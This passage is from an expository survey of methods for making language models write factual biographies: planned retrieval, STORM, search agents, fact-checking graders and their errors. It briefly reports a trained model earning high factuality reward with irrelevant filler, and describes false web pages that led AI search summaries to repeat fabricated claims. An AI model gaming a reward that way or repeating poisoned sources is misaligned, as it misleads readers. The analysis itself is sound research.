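The outline may also have increased the number of searches, because the model writes a set of questions for every paragraph when it has an outline and only one set when it doesn't. If that one set had fewer questions than the paragraph sets combined, the experiment varied the number of searches as well as whether they were planned.

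Planning doesn't help with every task. *When Learned Context Planning Fails to Beat Strong Retrieval* (2026) tested a trained planner on questions about long documents. The best method with a planner answered 34.2% correctly and the best search without one answered 36.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simple keyword matching scored 36.0%. Unlike a request for a biography, which contains only a name, a question already contains most of the words worth searching for, so a plan adds little.

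The last test concerned the questions that the search couldn't answer. Godbole and colleagues deleted them from the list in version B instead of marking them to be skipped:

| Subjects (text-unicorn-001) | Treatment | Strict (%) | Micro (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News events | Marked | 82.7 | 96.0 | 136 |
| News events | Deleted | 76.9 | 93.5 | 147 |
| Researchers | Marked | 81.8 | 93.8 | 105 |
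| Researchers | Deleted | 79.3 | 93.0 | 108 |

Without the markers, the news summaries were longer and had more unsupported sentences. The markers contain no facts about an event, but telling the model what to leave out seems to have prevented some invention. The effect is small. It is 5.8 points on the strict score, or three of 52 summaries, and it is even smaller for the researchers.

### A smaller model

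Godbole and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral 7B on the people with Wikipedia pages:

| Method | Strict (%) | Micro (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 11.7 | 71.1 | 168 |
| Single search, doubled results | 20.3 | 76.6 | 170 |
| Version A | 16.0 | 74.0 | 178 |
| Version B | 25.0 | 77.1 | 162 |

With Mistral, Version A, the better version with both Google models, did worse than doubling the results of one search. Godbole and colleagues suspect that Mistral is sensitive to how the prompt presents the search results. Version B scored highest, but its micro score was only half a point above the doubled search's. Its lead in the strict score was 4.7 points, less than one standard error for two samples of 81 people. For this model, there is only weak evidence that planning is better than pasting in more results.

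Version B also produced the shortest texts here. A list of answered questions may have led the wordy Mistral to write less, although it led the Google models to write more. Godbole and colleagues conclude that planned retrieval needs tuning for each model.

### What human readers preferred

A biography supported by its sources can still be uninformative, so Godbole and colleagues also had people compare texts from planned retrieval with texts from a single search. The three annotators were two of the paper's authors and a colleague who knew the purpose of the experiment. They compared 25 pairs of texts from each list without knowing which method had produced each text.

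The annotators saw little difference in fluency and had no preference in about nine out of ten pairs. Asked which text contained more distinct, relevant facts, they chose planned retrieval 55% of the time and the single search 17% of the time in one set of comparisons, and 54% and 18% in another. They had no preference in the rest.

The advantage was large for news events in both sets (60% to 8% and 64% to 0%). For older events, it was 75% to 17% in one set but only 32% to 20% in the other. With 25 pairs per list, each pair accounts for 4 percentage points, so these differences between lists are not very reliable.

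The annotators were told to ignore whether the facts were correct, so a text could win by containing more invented facts. This probably happened rarely, because the support scores were high. The annotators were also not told which method produced each text, but two of them had designed the experiment and may have recognised the longer texts.

### Question-and-answer blueprints

The list of questions and answers in version B comes from earlier research at Google. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) trained models to produce such a list, called a blueprint, before or while writing a summary. The models received their source documents in advance and did not search the web. The blueprint determined which facts to select and in what order.

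Datasets of summaries don't come with blueprints, so the researchers generated them. For a two-sentence summary about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, a program produced 18 candidate question-answer pairs and kept four. It discarded a pair if a question-answering model's answer differed from the pair's. For example, it dropped a pair that gave 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the car, because the text gave 1968. It then kept at most one pair for each claim and removed pairs that overlapped.

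Narayan and colleagues compared several designs based on LongT5, a model for long documents. The table shows the average share of summary sentences, in per cent, that an automatic checker found supported by the source:

| Source documents | No plan | Plan each sentence, then write it | Plan and text in separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that answer a question | 82.5 | 84.8 | 61.4 |
| Web pages about a film, company or animal | 56.1 | 64.4 | 49.7 |
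| Transcripts of television episodes | 8.4 | 20.8 | 1.2 |

Planning each sentence just before writing it worked best on all three datasets. But on the two sets of web pages, these summaries contained answers to fewer of the questions drawn from the human-written summaries than summaries from the model without a plan did.

Planned retrieval most resembles the design that did worst, since it also plans in one stage and writes in another. Narayan and colleagues say that design failed because its blueprints were poor. The model had to predict the whole blueprint, including the answers, before writing. In planned retrieval, the writing model produces only the questions, and the answers come from web pages. This may be why separating the stages did so much less harm there. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) later extended blueprints to text with citations, using one model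 that generates the questions and another that copies them from its input.

### Longer articles with STORM

While Godbole and colleagues were working on paragraphs, Shao, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford applied a similar idea to whole encyclopedia articles. Their 2024 paper, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, describes STORM, a system that researches a topic before outlining it.

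STORM begins by collecting the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. A language model uses these to derive five perspectives on the topic, and the system adds a sixth, that of a writer who covers the basic facts. For an article on the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, for instance, an event planner might ask about transport and the budget, which a general reader might not think of. For each perspective, the model plays a writer who questions an expert for up to five rounds. A model also plays the expert, answering from web searches. The model then drafts an outline from memory, revises it using the conversations, and writes the article section by section.

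Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 topics whose Wikipedia articles were new or heavily edited after the models' training ended. Because they had human-written articles for comparison, they could measure recall, which Godbole and colleagues did not. They counted how many of the people, places and other named things in the human article also appeared in the generated one:

| Method | Share of names included (%) |
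|---|---|
| From memory | 5.1 |
| One search on the topic | 7.6 |
| One search, outline, then a search for each section title | 12.6 |
| STORM | 14.1 |
| STORM without the outline | 7.4 |

Searching for each section title is the closest method to planned retrieval, and it accounts for 5.0 of the 6.5 points between one search and STORM. Without an outline, STORM lost its whole advantage over one search, even though it still had the conversations. Length may explain part of this, because an outline lets the model produce a long article by writing each section separately, while without one it has to write the whole article at once.

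Searching first does not always improve an outline. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, outlines based on the results of one search matched the headings of human-written articles less well than outlines written from memory, with recall scores of 74% and 80%. With GPT-4, the search helped slightly. Shao and colleagues think the weaker model struggled with so much unorganized information. Planned retrieval also bases its outline on raw search results, so it may have the same problem with weak models.

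Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles with those of the section-title method. Two editors judged each of 20 pairs, and they preferred STORM 26 times and the other method 14 times. If the 40 judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The editors rated STORM's articles clearly better organised but no more verifiable, with a verifiability score of 3.80 on a seven-point scale against 3.85 for the section-title method.

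An automatic checker found that the cited pages supported 85% of STORM's sentences. Most of the other sentences drew an unjustified inference or paraphrased a source badly, and few contained wholly invented material. The editors also noticed invented connections between true facts. More facts in the context give a model more opportunities for this kind of error. A question-by-question plan doesn't prevent it, because a model can answer every question correctly and still invent a link between two answers.

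### The cost in calls and searches

If an outline has P paragraphs and the model writes Q questions in all, planned retrieval requires P + 2 calls to the language model and Q + 1 web searches. Version B also has to run the question-answering model on every question. For STORM, each question takes three calls: one to ask it, one to turn it into search queries and one to write the answer. The next table assumes an outline of four paragraphs with four questions each for planned retrieval, and conversations of full length for STORM:

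| Method | Model calls | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 1 | 0 |
| Single-search generation | 1 | 1 |
| Planned retrieval | 6 | 17 |
| STORM, before writing the article | 94 | 30 or more |

On these assumptions, writing about all 472 people and events in the central study would take about 8,000 searches with planned retrieval, compared with 472 with one search each. The delay grows less than the number of calls, because a program can generate the questions for different paragraphs in parallel, then run all the searches in parallel. Godbole and colleagues acknowledge that the extra calls may slow the process and suggest training smaller models to write the plans.

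STORM's conversations take a lot of computation because the model has to process each answer before generating the next question. Shao and colleagues tested a lighter variant that generated the same number of questions all at once, as planned retrieval does for each paragraph, so no question could follow up on an earlier answer. The variant found about 40 different sources per article instead of 100, and with GPT-3.5 its outlines scored 78% for matching the human headings, compared with 86% for STORM's.

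In a recent test, planning improved a research agent's accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compared two versions of the agent on 150 difficult questions. One kept its notes as ordinary prose, and the other also had a plan with its findings attached to the relevant subquestions. The plan raised accuracy from 41.3% to 58.0%, while the average amount of text processed per question grew by 29%, from 1.38 to 1.78 million tokens (words or parts of words). The agent could revise its plan up to five times as it found more information, so the gain may have come from the revisions as much as from having a plan at the start.

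## Agents that keep searching

A search agent works in a loop. The model reads the latest results, chooses the next query based on everything found so far, and decides when to stop. This lets it follow up on what the results reveal, which it can't do in planned retrieval because it writes all its questions in advance.

Repeated searching should help most when one fact leads to another. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, give the example of an official called John Smith. A search for "John Smith government" is too broad, but once a page shows that he was an assistant secretary at the US Department of Commerce, the model can search for "Commerce Assistant Secretary 2015". They had a model extract the career records of 398 politicians, once from an agent's research and once from Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, the agent's research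 raised recall by 31 percentage points and lowered precision by 5. Even when the agent couldn't use Wikipedia, recall was 24 points higher. The agent made 15 to 25 searches per person, and each biography cost about $0.21.

### Four hundred politicians

*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tested several models on this kind of task, with 200 US legislators and 200 cabinet politicians from other countries as the subjects.

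Language models fill three roles in the system. The supervisor keeps a summary of the findings and a to-do list of gaps. At each turn, it either gives the searcher one task or ends the run. The searcher writes queries for the task, opens promising pages and copies relevant passages into an archive. At the end, the coder compiles a list of dated jobs, degrees, party posts and relatives from the supervisor's report and the archive. Zhu scores this list, so the test doesn't cover errors a model makes when joining facts into prose.

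In one run, an agent researched the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim. Its first round of searches found his year of birth, his time as party leader and his ministerial posts, but left a gap from 1985 to 1987. The next round found that he spent those years as a consultant at Norges Handikapforbund, an organisation for disabled people. In the last round, the agent looked for his early schools around Bislett, the part of Oslo where he grew up, and found them in a newspaper's fact box. A plan written after a single search on his name would probably not have included a question about Bislett.

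### Scoring against a growing list

Zhu calculates F1 at two levels. At the event level, a job entry counts as correct if the role, organisation and years match the reference list. At the attribute level, the exact official title must also match, and the start and end months must each be within one month of those in the list.

No complete record of these politicians' careers exists, so Zhu compiled a list of facts the agents found. Early runs supplied the first entries. When a later run produced a new fact, a judge model checked it against the passages the run had archived and added it to the list if the passages supported it. Facts already on the person's Wikipedia page don't count, so the scores measure what an agent finds beyond that page.

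Suppose the list for a minister has 20 facts, and an agent states 14 facts, 12 of which are on the list. If the archive supports one of the other two, that fact joins the list, making 21. The agent's precision is then 13/14, or 93%, and its recall is 13/21, or 62%.

Any fact that every agent missed is missing from the list, so true recall is probably lower than the reported figures. Reported precision may also be slightly too high, because the judge's instructions favour "likely true" when the evidence is thin. Zhu checked 2,243 accepted facts with a separate search service and found that 82 of them, or 3.7%, were false. One entry in Solheim's biography, "sibling NA", gives no information but counts as fully supported.

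### More omissions than inventions

The table gives precision and recall at the event level. Unless marked otherwise, the agent started with the text of the person's Wikipedia page.

| Agent | Precision, US | Recall, US | Precision, non-US | Recall, non-US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.890 | 0.703 | 0.872 | 0.620 |
| Grok-4-Fast, no page | 0.898 | 0.691 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.896 | 0.529 | 0.867 | 0.579 |
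| Gemini-2.5-Flash, no page | 0.841 | 0.580 | 0.813 | 0.513 |
| Qwen-3 225B | 0.816 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.310 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 0.811 | 0.389 | 0.748 | 0.276 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.912 | 0.678 | 0.892 | 0.577 |

Every agent's precision was well above its recall. For every 100 listed facts about US politicians, Grok-4-Fast missed about 30 and added about 9 wrong ones. For the other politicians, it missed about 38 and again added about 9.

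Its event-level F1 was 0.768 for US politicians and 0.712 for the others. The gap may be due to the language of the sources, since the agents had to read many pages in languages other than English. But the US group consists of legislators and the other group of cabinet members, so the type of career may also matter.

Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial research agent, has a published F1 of 0.778 for US politicians, slightly higher than Grok-4-Fast's. Gemini's figure equals the F1 calculated from its average precision and recall, while Grok-4-Fast's appears to be an average of individual F1 scores, which is normally lower. Calculated from average precision and recall, Grok-4-Fast's F1 would be 0.786.

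At the attribute level, Grok-4-Fast's F1 fell to 0.501 for US politicians and 0.475 for the others. Precision also fell, to 0.595 and 0.572, so the agents were less reliable on titles and months than on events. The scores don't separate missing months from wrong ones, but Solheim's biography contains some wrong months. The agent's list has him chairing an OECD committee until December 2016 and running the UN Environment Programme from January 2016, whereas the reference list has him changing jobs in June 2016. January and December look like defaults for an unknown month, added by either the model or the program that formats the dates.

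The attribute-level averages should be read with some caution. When Grok-4-Fast wrote about US politicians from memory, it scored 0.248 at the attribute level and 0.216 at the event level. The attribute-level score should not be higher, because every attribute match is also an event match. The two averages may therefore cover different sets of people.

PolitNuggets has one author, who had a limited budget and ran mostly cheap models in late 2025. Stronger models might miss less information.

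### What the agent has in front of it

Grok-4-Fast did more searching and reading when it started without the Wikipedia page, but its research was hardly less complete. Its average number of search steps rose from 11.2 to 14.5 and the text it processed from about 395,000 to 461,000 tokens, while its F1 for US politicians fell only from 0.768 to 0.766. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 13.5 steps to 18.0 and processed 38% more text. Its F1 rose for US politicians but fell for the others.

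The archive had a clearer effect on accuracy. When Zhu removed it, leaving the supervisor with only the searcher's summaries, event-level F1 fell by about 0.05. A summary might record that someone was a minister from 2007 to 2012 but omit the exact title or a second post held at the same time.

Zhu also tested how well models use evidence that is already in their context. Four models wrote biographies from material that Grok-4-Fast had collected, without searching themselves. They received either the archive, at about 30,000 tokens, or the full text of all the pages, at about 300,000. The table shows event-level F1:

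| Model | Archive, US | Full pages, US | Archive, non-US | Full pages, non-US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.674 | 0.655 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.626 | 0.538 | 0.616 | 0.539 |
| Qwen-3 225B | 0.621 | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.551 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 0.572 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.528 |

All eight scores were lower with the full pages, even though these contain everything in the archive and more. In a similar comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that selected passages raised recall by 17 points over Wikipedia and lowered precision by 1, while full pages raised recall by 9 and lowered precision by 3. A context can therefore contain the necessary facts in a form that the model uses poorly.

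The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.25 from memory alone, so missing facts still mattered a great deal. Qwen-3 225B scored 0.499 on US politicians when it did its own searches and 0.621 when it used Grok-4-Fast's archive, so a large part of its weakness was in finding the evidence.

### Deciding when to stop

The supervisor is instructed to give up on a gap after three failed attempts, but it has to count the attempts itself. The hard limit is 100 model calls per run. GPT-5 mini often reached that limit while repeating the same searches, and Zhu dropped it from the comparison.

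Agents seem to keep searching even when they can identify useless results. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that required two facts and a search tool that the researchers could make fail. The agents labelled the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of the questions. Most kept searching until their budget of eight actions ran out.

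Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly. Telling the smaller models about the budget made them answer at the last possible moment, and doubling the budget made them answer twice as late. A program that blocked further searches after five useless results worked better, raising every model's success rate when the tool was failing.

The remedy doesn't transfer directly to biographies. When the program forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, the model got 114 of 284 questions right, largely from memory. That is a good result on a test that counts unanswered questions as wrong, but in a biography the other 170 answers could become invented facts. The agent would do better to leave the item out.

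Searching too long can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested Search-R1, a model trained to search, on 200 questions. The model made about 27% of its searches when it could already answer correctly. On ten questions, it had the right answer at some point but gave a wrong one after searching further.

Other agents stop searching too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes shopping agents that often state that they have searched enough when they haven't. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the paper's hardest tasks, it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of products. An agent researching a biography could make a similar mistake when the subject's own publicity fills the first page of results.

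### Commercial research agents

Short questions about people have become fairly easy for models that can search. PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. Without browsing, o3 got 59% right and had a hallucination rate of 33%, according to OpenAI figures that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. OpenAI's 2025 system card *ChatGPT agent* reports 97% and 2% for o3 with browsing, and 94% and 4% for ChatGPT agent, which can always browse. But an agent writing a biography also has to work out which facts to look for, which PersonQA questions already specify.

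*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well commercial agents write whole articles. The agents had to write their own versions of 100 Wikipedia articles without consulting Wikipedia. The originals were written in 2025 on subjects including history, warfare, sport and music, and had passed the site's review for "Good Article" status. Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research covered 31% of the facts in the originals, the most of any agent, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 25%.

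Between 8% and 11% of the commercial agents' statements contradicted Wikipedia, and between 3% and 7% contradicted the pages they cited. Omission was again the larger problem, though a research report can leave out much of a long encyclopedia article and still be good. The scoring also reduced coverage for some agents. Perplexity's agent cited the forbidden Wikipedia page for 34% of its statements, and Wang and colleagues discarded those statements before measuring coverage, even if other pages would have supported them.

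Newer agents also leave out a lot. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents broad research requests and checked their reports against hidden lists of facts drawn from linked Wikipedia pages. Claude Opus 5 had the best coverage, at 57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 48%. These figures combine breadth across a topic with depth within each part of it, so they aren't comparable with the 31%. The lists average about 306 items per request, more than most readers would expect a report to cover.

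### Checking each sentence during writing

An agent can also use the loop to check its own writing. *AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes short biographies in classical Chinese. It uses a fixed collection of historical texts, about 220,000 characters long, instead of the open web. The researchers had expert-written biographies of 173 historical figures and used most of them for training.

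The system retrieves passages about the person and starts writing. After each sentence, a verifier splits it into atomic claims and checks them against the passages. If the passages don't contain a claim, the system rewrites it. If the passages contradict a claim, a router sends it to one of five correction tools. One converts dates from imperial reigns to the Western calendar, for example, and another searches online for specialist knowledge such as ancient place names. When the sources disagree, the system asks a human expert. Correcting each sentence before writing the next is meant to stop one error from leading to others.

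Human experts then looked for errors in the biographies:

| System | Biographies with an error (%) | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| AIstorian | 39.3 | 0.43 |
| AIstorian without the checking agents | 57.1 | 1.14 |
| Best competing system | 75.0 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with AIstorian's retrieval | 96.4 | 3.41 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 biographies, of which 16 had errors without the checking agents and 11 had errors with them. A difference of five biographies could be due to chance. The total number of wrong claims fell proportionally more, from about 32 to 12, although the human expert may have contributed to that drop.

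The retrieval step found 94% of the relevant passages, so missing context can explain only some of the errors. Qwen2.5-72B used the same retrieval index and is about ten times the size of AIstorian's model, but it made mistakes in 27 of the 28 biographies. The smaller model had trained on expert-written biographies, and part of that training taught it to pick out the right facts from passages mixed with irrelevant documents.

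## Errors in the checking itself

In most studies, a checker's mistake changes only the score, but in AIstorian it changes the biography, because the system rewrites any sentence its verifier finds no support for. A checker can reject a true statement because it lacks the evidence or overlooks it. It can also accept a statement that is false, or one that is true but unrelated to the person. A checker with only the staff profile of Clara Venn, the invented marine biologist, would reject the claim that she plays the cello, even if she does, and would accept the wrong year.

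### Wikipedia or the whole web

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared two sources of evidence for the same biographies. The biographies came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and five versions of it that the researchers had trained with methods meant to improve factuality. The researchers used the verifier VeriScore to check each claim, first against ten web search results and then against extracts from the subject's Wikipedia article.

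With Wikipedia instead of web results as the evidence, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and its average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for every version that answered at length. Nearly all the claims with support in Wikipedia also had support on the web, but Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Some of the loss may have occurred because the researchers split the articles into 25-word extracts for searching, so a claim could fail if its support was spread over two sentences.

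Two of the training methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, also changed rank. They scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against web evidence, but above it when checked against Wikipedia. The web scores were within 1.3 points of each other, so their order may be due to chance. But FactGRPO's lead with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so a researcher who used only Wikipedia could have reported that the training worked.

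A claim can remain unsettled even when a search returns web pages to check it against. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. For each claim, three professional annotators inspected up to ten web pages. Only two claims had no page to inspect, yet 559 (29%) were labelled "not enough information".

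### Evidence that the checker overlooks

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also includes an audit of VeriScore's verdicts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 200 of them from biographies, without seeing the automatic labels. Using only the search results, they labelled a claim as supported if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it. Where both gave the same label, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In the other 35% of those rejections, both researchers found support in the search results that VeriScore had missed.

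A correction for these errors can change a measured rate a great deal. If m is the measured precision, and the two shares hold for all of a model's claims, the corrected precision is

0.97m + 0.35(1 − m)

VeriScore accepts 351 of every 1,000 claims from the untrained model (m = 0.351), and about 340 of those are supported. It rejects the other 649, but about 227 of those are also supported. The corrected precision is therefore 57%, and the unsupported rate falls from 65% to 43%.

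This calculation assumes that VeriScore has the same error rate in every biography, and the same rate whether or not the two people agreed on a claim. It also assumes that relevance doesn't affect the error rate, because the sample contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims. The sample was also small. The reported agreement rates imply that only about 80 rejected claims had matching human labels, so the 65% has a margin of error of about 10 points. With that margin, the corrected precision could be anywhere from 50% to 63%.

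On the same assumptions, the correction shrinks the difference between two models to 62% of its measured size, so a 5-point lead becomes about 3 points. But these shares shouldn't be applied to a much more accurate model, such as GPT-4o writing 100-word biographies, because when nearly every claim has support, a larger share of the rejections will usually be mistakes.

The researchers also audited the verdicts based on Wikipedia and confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections. The same correction would raise the untrained model's Wikipedia precision from 14% to about 30%, still far below 57%. VeriScore's errors therefore don't explain the gap between Wikipedia and the web.

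Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, directly separated errors caused by missing evidence from errors made when the evidence was available. They had a model with 9 billion parameters judge 293 claims from public fact-checking datasets, which include evidence identified by people for 228 of the claims. In one condition, the model searched a small collection containing little besides that evidence. Even so, 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted were still labelled as lacking evidence. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It reached no verdict on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict but was overruled by a program that checks verdicts for consistency.

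One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage for that verdict, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

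When the model had to search the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More complex search methods, including an agent that chose its own searches, didn't recover the loss. So a checker can fail because the evidence is hard to find, and it can still give a wrong verdict after finding it.

### Supported claims that should not count

VeriScore also gives credit for true statements that contain no information about the person. One of the trained models, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The training reward, which counts supported claims in much the same way as VeriScore, gave this answer 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same model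 wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

Each model that answered at length included supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points, but the real effect is probably smaller because the filter, another language model, also removed some relevant claims. Where the two human annotators agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

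Some errors begin when a program splits the text into claims. VeriScore extracted song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and counted them as supported, although a title alone is not a claim. From another biography it extracted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as separate claims and gave credit for both. In the audit, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

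The extraction is also unstable. When the researchers scored the same texts twice, VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A model's score can therefore change between scoring runs even when its text and the evidence stay the same. Comparing two models on the same people removes much of the variation between subjects, but it doesn't remove this noise.

### More evidence for the central study

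Godbole and colleagues tested whether planned retrieval scored better only because it gave their checker more evidence. They took text-unicorn-001's single-search summaries of the news events and checked them again, this time against the results of both the single search and version B of planned retrieval. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Text and evidence | Strict | Macro | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|
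| Single search, its own snippets | 67.3 | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| Single search, enlarged set | 69.2 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
| Version B, enlarged set | 82.7 | 95.9 | 96.0 |

Godbole and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is fair for the strict score. It rose by one summary in 52, closing 12% of the gap to version B. But the enlarged evidence closed about 29% of the gap in the micro score, and nearly one in five of the sentences first counted as unsupported had support in the additional results.

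Planned retrieval keeps most of its advantage when both methods are checked against the same evidence. In that test, 4% of version B's sentences lacked support, compared with nearly 10% for the single search. But the additional results came from searches for version B's questions, so they may still lack support for true details that appear only in the single-search summaries. A separate search for each rejected sentence might find more support. Godbole and colleagues report this test for only one model and one list. The effect could be larger for the conference organisers, whose details are probably scattered over more obscure pages.

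A larger set of evidence can also raise a score by mistake, because a sentence needs only one supporting passage to count as supported. Suppose a checker wrongly finds support once in every 1,000 times it compares an unsupported sentence with an irrelevant passage, and these mistakes are independent. It would accept about 1% of unsupported sentences with 10 passages, and about 16% with 170 passages, which 17 searches might return. These mistakes could account for some of the gain from the enlarged set, though both methods face the same risk when they share evidence.

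Godbole and colleagues advise readers to use their checker's scores to rank methods and not to trust the absolute values. The comparison between Wikipedia and the web is a reason to be cautious about rankings too, at least when methods are only a few points apart. Version B's 13-point lead in the strict score with equal evidence is less likely to depend on the choice of pages.

### Disagreements between graders and people

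Researchers usually test an automatic grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to find factual errors in answers to prompts like those ChatGPT users send. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted, and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. The 75% doesn't apply to the biographies, which OpenAI graded with o3 and a different procedure.

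OpenAI's reading is plausible, since a model with a search tool may look up details that a person would leave unchecked. But OpenAI's own staff judged the disagreements, and the company doesn't report how many they inspected or how often they sided with the grader. With 75% agreement, the grader's error rate could also be 25 points higher or lower than the people's if all the disagreements went the same way.

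*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports disagreements in the opposite direction. Fifteen researchers judged 80 claims from model-written reports against the sources those reports cited. In 85% of the disagreements, the model grader called a claim fully supported and the researcher didn't. Many of the disagreements involved claims from one system, Elicit, that the researchers found confusing. Without those claims, agreement on full support rose to 75%. This matches OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's grader was stricter than people and this one was more lenient.

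People are not a very reliable standard either. For *DeepFact* (2026), experts with doctoral-level knowledge checked claims in research reports on questions they had proposed in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, and the experts had to do well on these to receive full pay. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so a perfect grader would have disagreed with them on nearly two in five.

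Much of the difficulty of checking a claim seems to be finding the right passage. Niwa and colleagues gave two more annotators 50 claims along with the passages behind the original labels, and all three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims. The two annotators in the VeriScore audit had to look through up to ten search results for each claim, and they agreed only 78% of the time. The studies used different claims and labels, so the comparison is rough. Still, a grader that agrees with people 75% of the time may do about as well as another person would.

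### Pages that support false claims

A checker can find the right passage, read it correctly and still accept a falsehood if the passage itself is false. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged Daejon Love and an alleged accomplice with fraud over investments that didn't exist. According to the prosecutors' news release, *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026), Love often claimed to play American football for the San Francisco 49ers. CBS News later reported, in *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted*, that he had been indicted for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The charges remain accusations unless a court convicts him.

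Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document in which investigators wrote that, because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". The news release doesn't mention AI. Love had posted on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured receiver for the team. He also shared screenshots of a Google AI Overview that repeated the claim, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that Dupré cites.

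A biography that called Love a 49ers player could have passed an attribution check against his own posts. Finding the claim on several sites might have raised a checker's confidence, although the same man had written all the posts. The shared screenshot looked like another source but was based on the earlier ones. The team's roster, which didn't include his name, would have been better evidence, but a checker that accepts any claim with one supporting passage doesn't weigh the two against each other.

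ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found a company website of this kind in 2026. Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals is a real company registered in Texas, but its website appeared to be fictional. The site claimed more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil at six sites worldwide. It also had short biographies of the executives, including a chief executive called Sarah Jenkins, described as having more than 20 years in the industry. Reporters found no trace of her or her colleagues elsewhere. Some of the phone numbers were listed online under a baklava caterer and a taxi service, and the page's code contained a leftover message from a $2.99-a-month AI website builder.

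Google's AI Overviews repeated the company's description of itself and listed it as a notable winner of an award it claimed to have won. A model that searched for Sarah Jenkins and copied the site faithfully would have written an entirely false biography with a source for every claim. Searching for more details would have made the biography longer but no more accurate.

Google told ProPublica that there might be no high-quality information for uncommon search terms. The names of little-documented people are uncommon search terms too. A false page about an obscure executive may be the only page about them, whereas a famous footballer has thousands of others. The page doesn't have to be part of an elaborate website. ProPublica mentions a BBC reporter who published an article naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, and Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim.

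A page that was correct when written can also support a claim that is now false. A profile written in 2020 may list a job that the person left in 2022. Niwa and colleagues therefore give the checker a reference date and ask whether the claim was true on that date. The answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

They also accept evidence only from a preset list of 1,397 domains, which includes those of government bodies, universities, verified companies and established news organisations, and excludes blogs and microblogs. A similar list for the United States would probably have excluded Love's posts and the Brownsville site. It would also exclude many personal pages and small local sites, which may be the only sources for true details about obscure people. The checker would then accept fewer invented executives but reject more true statements about real ones.

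## What the rates show about missing context

If language models invent facts because a request calls for facts that are in neither their memory nor their context, the share of unsupported statements should fall as the context covers more of the needed facts, and a model whose context covers all of them should invent almost nothing. Extra documents should help only if they add needed facts to the context. Telling the model which facts are missing should also help, because the model then no longer has to supply them.

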